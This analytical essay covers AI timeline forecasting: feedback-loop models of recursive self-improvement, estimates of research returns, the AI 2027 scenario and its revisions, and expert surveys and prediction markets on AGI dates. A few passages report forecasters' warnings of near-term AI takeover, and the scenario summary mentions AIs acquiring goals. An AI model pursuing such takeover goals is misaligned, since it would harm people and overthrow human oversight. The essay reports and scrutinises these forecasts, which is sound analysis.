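| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3 years |
| 1 | equally long | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 27 years |
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 9,000 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good, so a modest difference in r determines whether the transformation happens within two years or takes a generation.

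With r = 2, the equation fits infinitely many doublings into the first 20.5 months. That can't happen, partly because a company needs time to train and test each new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organisation Forethought, shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Even without that, growth could be faster than exponential.

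*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds this delay into a similar model. Its threshold is based on a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, which compares how much one improvement raises later research productivity with how much harder further progress becomes. If the number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Extra money and staff speed up progress, but they don't change the number and can't make gains compound faster than a certain rate. For example, if the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes four months, an initial advantage takes almost seven months to double, however much research the company does.

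Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can form a self-sustaining loop together even when none has one alone. Suppose each of two laboratories keeps a factor of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. The total is 1.1, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. Burtsev uses numerical scenarios to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate where the industry stands.

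### How compute and missing skills can stop the loop

AI research also requires chips for experiments. In Cotra's model, research effort rises only with the square root of labour, so doubling S on a fixed number of chips raises R by only 1.41 times:

growth rate = k × S^(a/2−b)

Progress now accelerates only if r exceeds 2. The threshold would be lower if better software also reduced the compute that experiments need. It would be higher if it were harder to replace experiments with labour than the square root implies, and in the extreme case extra AI labour would eventually add nothing. Cunningham and colleagues say the available estimates of how well labour can replace experiment compute are inconclusive.

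Training compute may be a further limit. Gundlach and colleagues, as summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for large training runs, compared with 1.5-fold for small ones. If better algorithms help only in ever larger runs, a company with a fixed supply of chips would eventually run out of useful improvements. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept buying more chips. With a fixed supply, people or AI systems might look for different algorithms.

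Work that AI can't do is another way for the loop to stall. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats research as a set of tasks, of which AI can do a share α and people must do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort can't exceed this multiple of what the human researchers could do alone:

maximum = (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, and a σ of 0 means it can't. If AI can do 60% of the tasks, the maximum is 2.5 when σ is 0 and about 10 when σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's value. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is 10 when σ is 0 and about 370 when σ is 0.61.

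If α stops rising, research effort levels off. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows however large r is. A self-sustaining loop requires AI to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and to take over the remaining ones quickly. Making AI capable of more tasks isn't enough on its own, because the same chips then have to cover more work. In Tadepalli's model, the loop can sustain itself without ever reaching full automation if the human share shrinks fast enough.

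### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from history. If software and research inputs have both grown at steady rates, the growing difficulty of ideas must just have cancelled the growth in effort, which gives

r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research inputs

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains this conventional method. If software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, r is 1. The method assumes that AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns that human researchers have faced.

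Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It gives about a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate once AI had automated AI research. The estimate adjusts for compute bottlenecks and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. On the assumptions in the table above, ten doublings would take 15 months at the top of this range and 9,000 years at the bottom, so the speed of progress remains very uncertain.

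Forethought separately estimates the size of the initial jump. It expects full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Such a jump shortens every doubling by the same factor but doesn't change r. Patel's recent argument for an intelligence explosion, which Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes, depends partly on such a jump. He calculates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much per week as a person. By Cotra's square-root rule, 50 times the labour would make algorithmic progress about 7 times as fast, close to Forethought's median. Progress could still slow down after a jump this large.

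Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, both of which must exceed 1 for self-improvement to sustain itself. The efficiency figure, which plays the role of r, is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), and the capability figure is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). He derives the capability figure by combining the growth of METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths. He assumes that tasks become rarer with length in a regular way, so that each doubling of the horizon removes a constant fraction of the work that people still do. This assumption is a weak point because some research tasks may be hard for AI for reasons other than length.

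Self-improvement sustained itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That share was zero in the 20% of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the 20% with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. His model leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, so 49% is probably too high if those limits matter.

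The closeness of the two central estimates, 1.2 and 1.07, only weakly confirms them because both depend on the history of algorithmic progress. Researchers can't observe this progress directly and usually infer it from whatever improvement compute doesn't explain.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's loop is strong enough, with people still doing part of the work. Their condition is

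loop strength = r × g × 6.5 > 1

where g is the proportional gain in research effort from one additional point on the ECI. The factor 6.5 comes from the historical relation between training compute and the index, on the assumption that better algorithms raise the score just as more compute does. They set r to 1, because they estimate that efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if each point adds at least 15% to research effort.

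Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain. Cunningham and colleagues assume there was no gain at that release, which makes the productivity increase about 9% per point. They consider even this estimate too high, and conclude that feedback loops "are not currently strong enough", though the loops appear to be strengthening.

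Their formula also shows why others reach different conclusions. The table below varies two inputs and keeps the rest the same. The rows for METR's May survey use the reported rise in the value of work, from 1.3 to 2 times in a year, while the index rose by about 14 points. The rows in which labour counts for half use Cotra's square root, because research effort includes experiments as well as labour. The last column uses a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list.

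| Evidence on productivity | Gain per ECI point | Loop strength, efficiency growing 3-fold a year | Loop strength, efficiency growing 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, counted in full | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Anthropic staff, labour counts for half | 4.3% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| METR survey, counted in full | 3.1% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| METR survey, labour counts for half | 1.5% | 0.10 | 0.21 |

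Naam claims that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The two rows based on METR's survey give the same range if efficiency grows threefold a year, so his figure is reasonable if that survey and the lower estimate of efficiency growth are right. If the Anthropic staff's estimate is accepted in full and the higher growth rate is right, the loop already sustains itself.

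The value of r also depends on how fast research inputs grow. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs now grow much faster than threefold a year while efficiency growth stays the same, r and every figure in the table are lower.

The returns to effort could also fall as agents replace people. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that many agents working in parallel solve more problems, and faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. Historical estimates of r already include duplicated work among human researchers, but they would be too high for AI if copies of one model, which tend to have the same ideas, duplicate more. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that a swarm of agents can solve an exceptionally hard problem, but not how much a smaller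 swarm would have achieved.

### When the chip supply grows too

A company with better AI can earn more money and buy more chips, which lets it build even better AI. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this economic loop with the technological one. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the model, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

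This is compatible with the more cautious conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues (the economist Basil Halperin worked on both papers). The simulation starts with software research fully automated and lets chips and the wider economy grow, while the calculation for September 2026 describes research that people still lead. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop of 0.56 could sustain itself if the economic loops added another 0.44. But the economic loops are much slower because factories and power plants take years to build, so an explosion within months would have to come from software alone.

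Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to the Noahpinion post, they find that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit costs more than the last and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs alone don't rule out a self-sustaining loop, since b is positive in all these models. They rule it out only if difficulty grows faster than AI's contribution.

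### What the November 2026 evidence changes

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mainly because of AI, makes a strong loop more plausible. But a loop meets the threshold only if the pace would keep rising with fixed inputs, and a single increase can't establish that. Anthropic's inputs also kept growing. *Iron Makes Iron* reports sceptics' objection that the company's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Even if extra compute didn't cause the acceleration, progress might slow down if compute stopped growing.

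Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much the new evidence matters. Cotra thinks Anthropic may now need a tenfold labour uplift to sustain its doubled pace. Epoch's trend implies a rise of about 23 points between February 2025 and October 2026, so a tenfold uplift would mean about 10% per point, or 5% if labour counts for half. Both figures are below the 15% threshold, and the higher is almost the same as the September estimate.

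The gain per point may have risen recently, since the staff's estimate of their own productivity doubled in a few months. Taken literally and counted in full, that doubling would pass the threshold only if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher than the older one. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year on the company's own index, or 4.5 points in less than two months, so the gap was probably larger and the doubling probably fell short. But a point on one index may not equal a point on the other, and METR considered the poll very weak evidence, so the true gain per point could be above or below the threshold.

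METR's public time horizons show no clear further acceleration, but that doesn't settle the matter either. Burtsev shows that a loop just above the threshold amplifies gains so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress at first. A direct estimate would require the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research inputs inside a leading company, which outsiders still don't have.

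## How forecasting models turn trends into dates

Anyone forecasting a date for self-improvement has to estimate such quantities from outside. The AI Futures Project publishes its estimates and corrections, so readers can see how much each choice changes the result. During 2025 one of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, moved his median for fully automated coding from 2030 to mid-2032. In November 2026 he moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) from about 2030 to 2027.

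### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, summarises its scenario. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The US government draws the AI companies under its influence, China steals the leading American model, and an arms race follows.

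A scenario describes one path in detail, and any one path is unlikely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave the story's account of the goals its AIs acquire a probability of "maybe 10% or 20% or something". The group published its dated forecasts separately. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) treated 2027 as one of the most likely single years for the event that starts the story's takeoff, but their overall medians were 2030 and 2028. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch arrived at 2033.

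### From a time horizon to a date

The event in question is the arrival of a superhuman coder. With 5% of its computing budget, a company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Choosing the experiments isn't part of the definition. The simpler of the two methods that Lifland and Jurkovic used has four steps:

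1. They choose the time horizon on METR's tasks that a superhuman coder would need, at an 80% success rate.
2. They extend METR's trend until it reaches that horizon.
3. They add time for making the system fast and cheap enough, with a median of four months.
4. They shorten the wait because AI will help with the research on the way, and because companies have better models internally than in public (by about 1.2 months).

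For the first step, Jurkovic's median estimate of the required time horizon was 1.5 months, and Lifland's was 10 years. Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough if it were measured on real work and timed against the best people. He required a horizon 20 times as long on METR's tasks because they are tidier than real work and METR's human testers are less expert.

For the second step, they started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months in March 2025. They also had to decide whether later doublings would take just as long. These assumptions alone, without the adjustments in the last two steps, give the following dates.

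| Each doubling takes | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| the same time | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | early 2031 | early 2039 |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028, so the horizon a superhuman coder needs barely affects the forecast date. In the bottom row, disagreement over the required horizon shifts the date by eight years. Lifland gave the top and middle rows a 45% probability each, while Jurkovic gave them 40% and 50%.

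Their second method started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with numerical scores. An S-shaped curve fitted to past results projected that AI systems would saturate the benchmark in 2026. The forecasters then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, separated a system that could do this from a superhuman coder. Their medians for the individual gaps add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. They disagreed most about messy work without ready-made tests or feedback, which readers of METR's chart now disagree about too. Lifland allowed 6 months for this gap, Jurkovic 3 and FutureSearch 18.

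### The criticisms and the replies

Some readers asked why the group hadn't extended METR's line as an ordinary exponential, which would have made every predicted date years later. The group replied that the trend might already have sped up to a doubling every four months, that later doublings might come more easily, and that AI would speed up the research. Each reply is defensible, but all three shorten the forecast, and the data available in early 2025 were not enough to establish any of them.

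They also argued that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point reach infinity. That may be true, but it doesn't determine the date, because a curve that becomes vertical in 2028 and one that does so in 2045 could both fit the few data points then available.

The blogger titotal criticised the model's construction in detail, and Lifland and Kokotajlo worked with him on his objections. nostalgebraist argued that the model gave people who already doubted an early intelligence explosion no reason to change their minds. This is largely fair, since the group had nearly finished the scenario before METR published its chart. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a notice that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, which they considered unavoidable with so little evidence.

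Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after receiving feedback, which moved his time-horizon result from 2027 to 2029. The authors later found a programming error in how they had calculated the speedup from AI. If AI made progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the multiplier halfway should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The error had made the median about nine months earlier.

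### What the December 2025 model changed

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods with a single simulation, run many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. It still uses METR's trend, but makes it depend on the inputs to AI research instead of the date. The trend slows if growth in chips or staff slows, and accelerates if AI speeds up the research.

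The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI takes over all of a company's coding. In the second, it develops research taste until it matches the best human researcher, which makes it a SAR. The third covers what happens once people are no longer needed, with outcomes ranging from superintelligence within months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more chips arrive.

The new model's medians for automated coding were three to five years later than the old model's. The same people had carefully built both models to describe the same process, yet the results differed by more than the whole period from 2027 to 2030. Most of the change came from better modeling of how much AI helps before it has automated everything, and less came from new evidence.

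The forecasters then adjusted the results by judgement. With Lifland's settings, the model put automated coding in late 2030, and he moved this to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages. He still gave a 10% chance of it happening by mid-2027. Kokotajlo felt that automated coding couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. The group's latest update suggests that his intuition was more accurate than the model.

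### How the scenario's predictions for 2025 turned out

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. A preliminary update in July raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

The scenario places the takeoff in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, by the same arithmetic, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would delay the takeoff further unless help from AI made up for the slowdown.

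Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75% for the February data. A critic pointed out that benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for much of the 65%, while the speed-up of research by AI was only 17% of its predicted value. One of the authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's projections. Revenue shows that customers find the systems useful, but the research speed-up drives the scenario's takeoff, so its low value was the best reason in early 2026 to expect a later date.

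### New anchors in August 2026

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded much of what critics had said about time horizons. They said it was unclear which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does, and that disagreement over the shape of the curve could lead to vastly different predictions. They added two other ways of setting the target, company revenue and coding uplift, and preferred coding uplift.

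The uplift method extrapolates the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help. It assumes that the recent growth rate will continue. Respondents to METR's May survey, for example, reported a rise in uplift from 1.3 to 2 in the year to March 2026, so the part above 1 grew from 0.3 to 1. At that rate it would reach 3.3 in March 2027, for an uplift of 4.3, but the respondents expected an uplift of 2.5.

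These changes made the group's dates only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave even odds of a SAR before 2029.

### The update of 10 November

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic overturned those forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from the AI-attributable acceleration implied by METR's figures, which is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. That pace is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the group's, put the probability of an acceleration that high by November at less than 4%.

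They then calculated the arrival of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | SAR | Main evidence or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated research taste | July or September 2027 | recent pace of progress |
| Labour uplift | mid-2028 | staff's own estimates |
| Automation levels | late 2027 | Anthropic's ratings of its research tasks |
| Uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | capability scores, staff's estimates |
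| Tom Davidson's toy model | sometime in 2027 | software improvement sustains itself |
| AI Futures Model, matching runs only | February 2027 | METR's estimate of acceleration |

The research taste method assumes that taste keeps rising in a straight line at its recent rate until it reaches the level of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). It gives two dates because only one of the calculations allows for uncertainty about its settings. The labour method assumes that the productivity gains staff report will keep growing exponentially. Lifland and colleagues think this may be too cautious, but also that staff may exaggerate their gains.

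The method based on automation levels extrapolates Anthropic's chart of how much of the company's research AI does with different degrees of independence. A rough version uses only the share that Claude "led", which rose from about 1% to 26% between February and August. If the odds (that share divided by the rest) keep growing at the same rate, the share would pass 99% in about June 2027 and 99.9% in about October. This assumes that the last few tasks are no harder to automate than the first, and that leading a task under supervision is close to doing it without people.

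The fourth method extrapolates growth in the extra uplift that comes with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If staff's estimates are accurate, the trend reaches a SAR in December 2027. If AI contributed nothing meaningful a year ago, all of today's speed-up appeared within twelve months, and the steeper trend reaches a SAR in July.

Lifland and colleagues got the earliest date by filtering their existing simulation, keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September, and further automation led to a SAR in February 2027. The dates moved later when they also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026, because the runs that met both conditions grew more slowly than those that only had to meet the November condition.

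Lifland and colleagues conclude that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Anthropic has already postponed pretraining its next model until January 2027 at the earliest. A SAR in February 2027 would therefore have to come from an existing model or another company.

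### What to do with a 4% surprise

When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, the estimate of what happened or the model itself may be wrong. Filtering that treats the estimate as fact and leaves the rest of the model unchanged doesn't account for either possibility.

Suppose the 4% was a fair prior probability. Suppose also that METR had an 80% chance of reporting such a high figure if the acceleration was real and a 10% chance if it was much smaller. The probability of a real acceleration after the report would then be

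0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

The 80% and 10% are invented for illustration. Someone who trusts METR more, or who never believed the 4%, will arrive at a much higher probability. But a single report with its main evidence redacted should probably not have been enough to convince a forecaster who had taken the August model seriously.

Lifland and colleagues didn't take the 4% that seriously. They looked for reasons the model had gone wrong but couldn't reach strong conclusions. The model's failure weakens the February date in particular, because the surviving runs come from the extreme end of its results. The claim about research taste is also doubtful. The best models beat specialists on *TasteVal*, where the problem is fixed, but Claude Opus 4.8 did badly on open-ended research questions. The simple extrapolation of taste is easier to defend because it needs fewer assumptions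 about the present.

The new estimate is also hard to reconcile with the February grading, in which AI's contribution to research was at 17% of the scenario's value. Nine months later, it was estimated to be ahead of schedule. Progress may have accelerated very suddenly, or one of the two estimates may be badly wrong.

### Six methods, but not six witnesses

Five of the six methods reach a SAR in 2027, which looks like strong confirmation. It would be if their errors were independent. If *n* methods have the same typical error and any two have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average is smaller by the factor

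√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With six independent methods, averaging removes 59% of the error. With a correlation of 0.8 it removes only 9%.

The correlation between the methods' errors is unknown but must be high, because they all start from Anthropic or from the recent pace of progress, and several use the same capability scores or staff estimates. If Anthropic has been training its models more narrowly for benchmark-like tasks, most of the dates are too early for the same reason.

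METR's alternative figure for the acceleration, which covers models from all developers, is 1.4 instead of 1.9, a large difference in an input that the forecasts share. If 80% of that smaller increase came from AI, the AI-attributable acceleration would be 1.4 / 1.08, or about 1.3. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. With the lower figure, the evidence that overturned the August forecasts would therefore have been near the top of Greenblatt's range.

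The forecasters aren't fully independent either. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help or comments on her post about the METR report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the field as a small world and says that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, another prominent forecaster. Members of such a group can come to share views because good arguments spread quickly, but if several of them change their minds in the same week, their changes shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

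### Cotra, Christiano and Zvi

In 2020, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, and arrived at a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. Her November argument is much simpler. If Anthropic's researchers now do about a year's work in a month, and better AI keeps increasing that speedup, each advance brings the next one sooner. If this acceleration compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

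How fast the acceleration would compound depends on which quantity one extends. The acceleration that Lifland and colleagues used rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. If it keeps multiplying by the same factor every six months, it will reach 3.4 in November 2027. If instead the part above 1 keeps multiplying by a constant factor, as in their uplift method, that part will grow from 0.7 to 8.6 over the same year, for an acceleration of 9.6. Progress would then be almost three times as fast as under the first method, although both methods fit the same two values. The May value is less certain than the November one.

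Christiano is on OpenAI's board and was speaking in a personal capacity. He once argued for a slow takeoff, but in November, according to Mother Jones, he saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. In *AI #194*, Zvi quotes a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Both statements concern a catastrophe rather than a level of ability, and neither gives a percentage or a median date. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and the median date for a SAR in 2029 could say the same. Mother Jones calls the prediction of an overthrow by May an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom expect the extreme dangers a few years from now.

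Zvi agrees with the direction of these revisions but thinks some people went too far. He thinks many were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if, without a deliberate slowdown, none had arrived by the end of 2028. His median is therefore probably in 2028.

He also warns against treating an uneventful 2027 as a refutation, because a forecaster whose median is 2027 sees about a 50% chance that the event comes later. This is correct for a single forecast, but a group that keeps replacing its median can use the same defence indefinitely. A fairer test is to score the dated probabilities the group has published, including Kokotajlo's 4%.

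### Changing one assumption

Most of the November dates assume that AI is getting better at real research as fast as its benchmark scores rise. Naam denies this and expects the gap between benchmarks and real work to keep growing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is only a half to a third as long as on METR's suite, and that gap doesn't appear to be growing fast.

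A constant gap delays an early forecast only modestly. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, which take less than six months at METR's latest rate. With that delay, the dates obtained by extrapolating research taste move from July or September 2027 to the first quarter of 2028.

A difference in growth rates matters much more. Those two dates are about eight and ten months after the update's publication. The table shows what happens if research taste on real problems improves more slowly than the scores suggest and nothing else changes.

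| Share of the measured pace that carries over | SAR by extrapolated research taste |
|---|---|
| all | July or September 2027 |
| half | March or July 2028 |
| a quarter | mid-2029 or early 2030 |

The dates in every row, even the last, depend on Lifland and colleagues' estimate of how good AI's research taste is today. They would all be later if its taste is worse than estimated, and earlier if AI's help speeds up the research along the way, as in the filtered simulation. To choose between the rows, forecasters would need to repeatedly measure how well successive models do on the same open-ended research problems.

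## Expert surveys, prediction platforms and their record

The forecasters who revised their dates in November are a small group. Surveys and prediction platforms, which ask hundreds or thousands of people, have mostly given much later dates. But the latest large surveys closed before METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, so they can't reflect it.

### How a panel produces a date

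The organisers of a panel decide whom to ask, how to define the event and how to combine the answers. Any of these choices can move the forecast date by years.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) presents the latest round, held in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. Staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented because their employers publish less and less, and this may make the forecast dates too late. Some sceptics also stay away, which may make the dates too early. For example, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 round after reading the questions,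 many of which he thought took an "AI-doomer" perspective, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers. It compares their answers with those of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Anyone can enter a forecast on the platform Metaculus and revise it at any time.

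Most panels report a median, which can conceal changes in individual forecasts and disagreement between forecasters. Suppose five people expect AGI in 2029, 2032, 2050, 2075 and 2100. Their median is 2050. If the first two move to 2027 and the fourth to 2055, the median is still 2050, even though three of the five have changed their forecasts. Now suppose they put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60%, 35%, 5%, 2% and 1%. The median is 5% but the average is about 21%, and someone preparing for an early arrival would act differently depending on which figure they used.

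*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### The latest dates

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports survey answers given between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

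Headlines that give only "2050" leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The experts' conditional forecast is 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the overall median at about 2057. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

Metaculus has two main AGI questions. The easier one, on "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass a form of Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The harder one adds a stricter Turing test, tests of knowledge and programming, and a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions. Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026 shows a forecast of August 2028 for the easier question, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the harder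 one, from about 1,900.

In a small, more recent poll by the news site Cybernews, 103 researchers responded between 1 and 9 October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer is therefore around 2029.

| Source | Answers from | Event | Middle date |
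|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | the same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | list of July 2026 | one system passes four tests | August 2028 |
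| Metaculus | list of July 2026 | harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | about 2029 |

The dates span more than 20 years, partly because the definitions differ. Cybernews set a much lower bar than the Forecasting Research Institute, which requires AI to beat strong professionals in every office job. Definitions don't explain the whole range, though. AI Impacts, which asked different people than the Forecasting Research Institute did, has an earlier date even though its event includes physical work and is the most demanding in the table.

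### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts asks some researchers when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asks others when every occupation will be fully automatable. Because occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but in every round of the survey it has been decades later.

| Answers from | All tasks | All occupations |
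|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2116 |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 figure for occupations, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), is the median answer of 100 years, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which 2,778 researchers also gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and the same chance of machines doing every occupation by 2037.

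Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large. One possible explanation is that "every task" makes people think of ability, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons, priests and customers who prefer a person. The gap means that a survey date for full automation is accurate to within decades at best. Sarma and colleagues note that framing can also shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

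Survey results may also be reported as answers to a question that wasn't asked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked experts what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" one as the best match. It reported the result, 23%, as the chance that experts gave the "rapid" scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows why the difference matters. Suppose an expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. An expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress should then answer 36%. An answer of 23% would mean that the expert put the chance of rapid progress at only about 4%.

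The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording but defended asking panellists to forecast a future panel vote. Experts in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but a count of the panel's votes is enough to score the forecasts. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but not to leave out the direct question of which scenario will come true. The institute's AGI question also depends on a future vote, so a panellist could be nearly certain that AGI will arrive and still answer 80%, because some colleagues might vote that it hasn't.

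### What researchers expect of automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally completes whole research cycles by itself. They disagreed about what would follow and when, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

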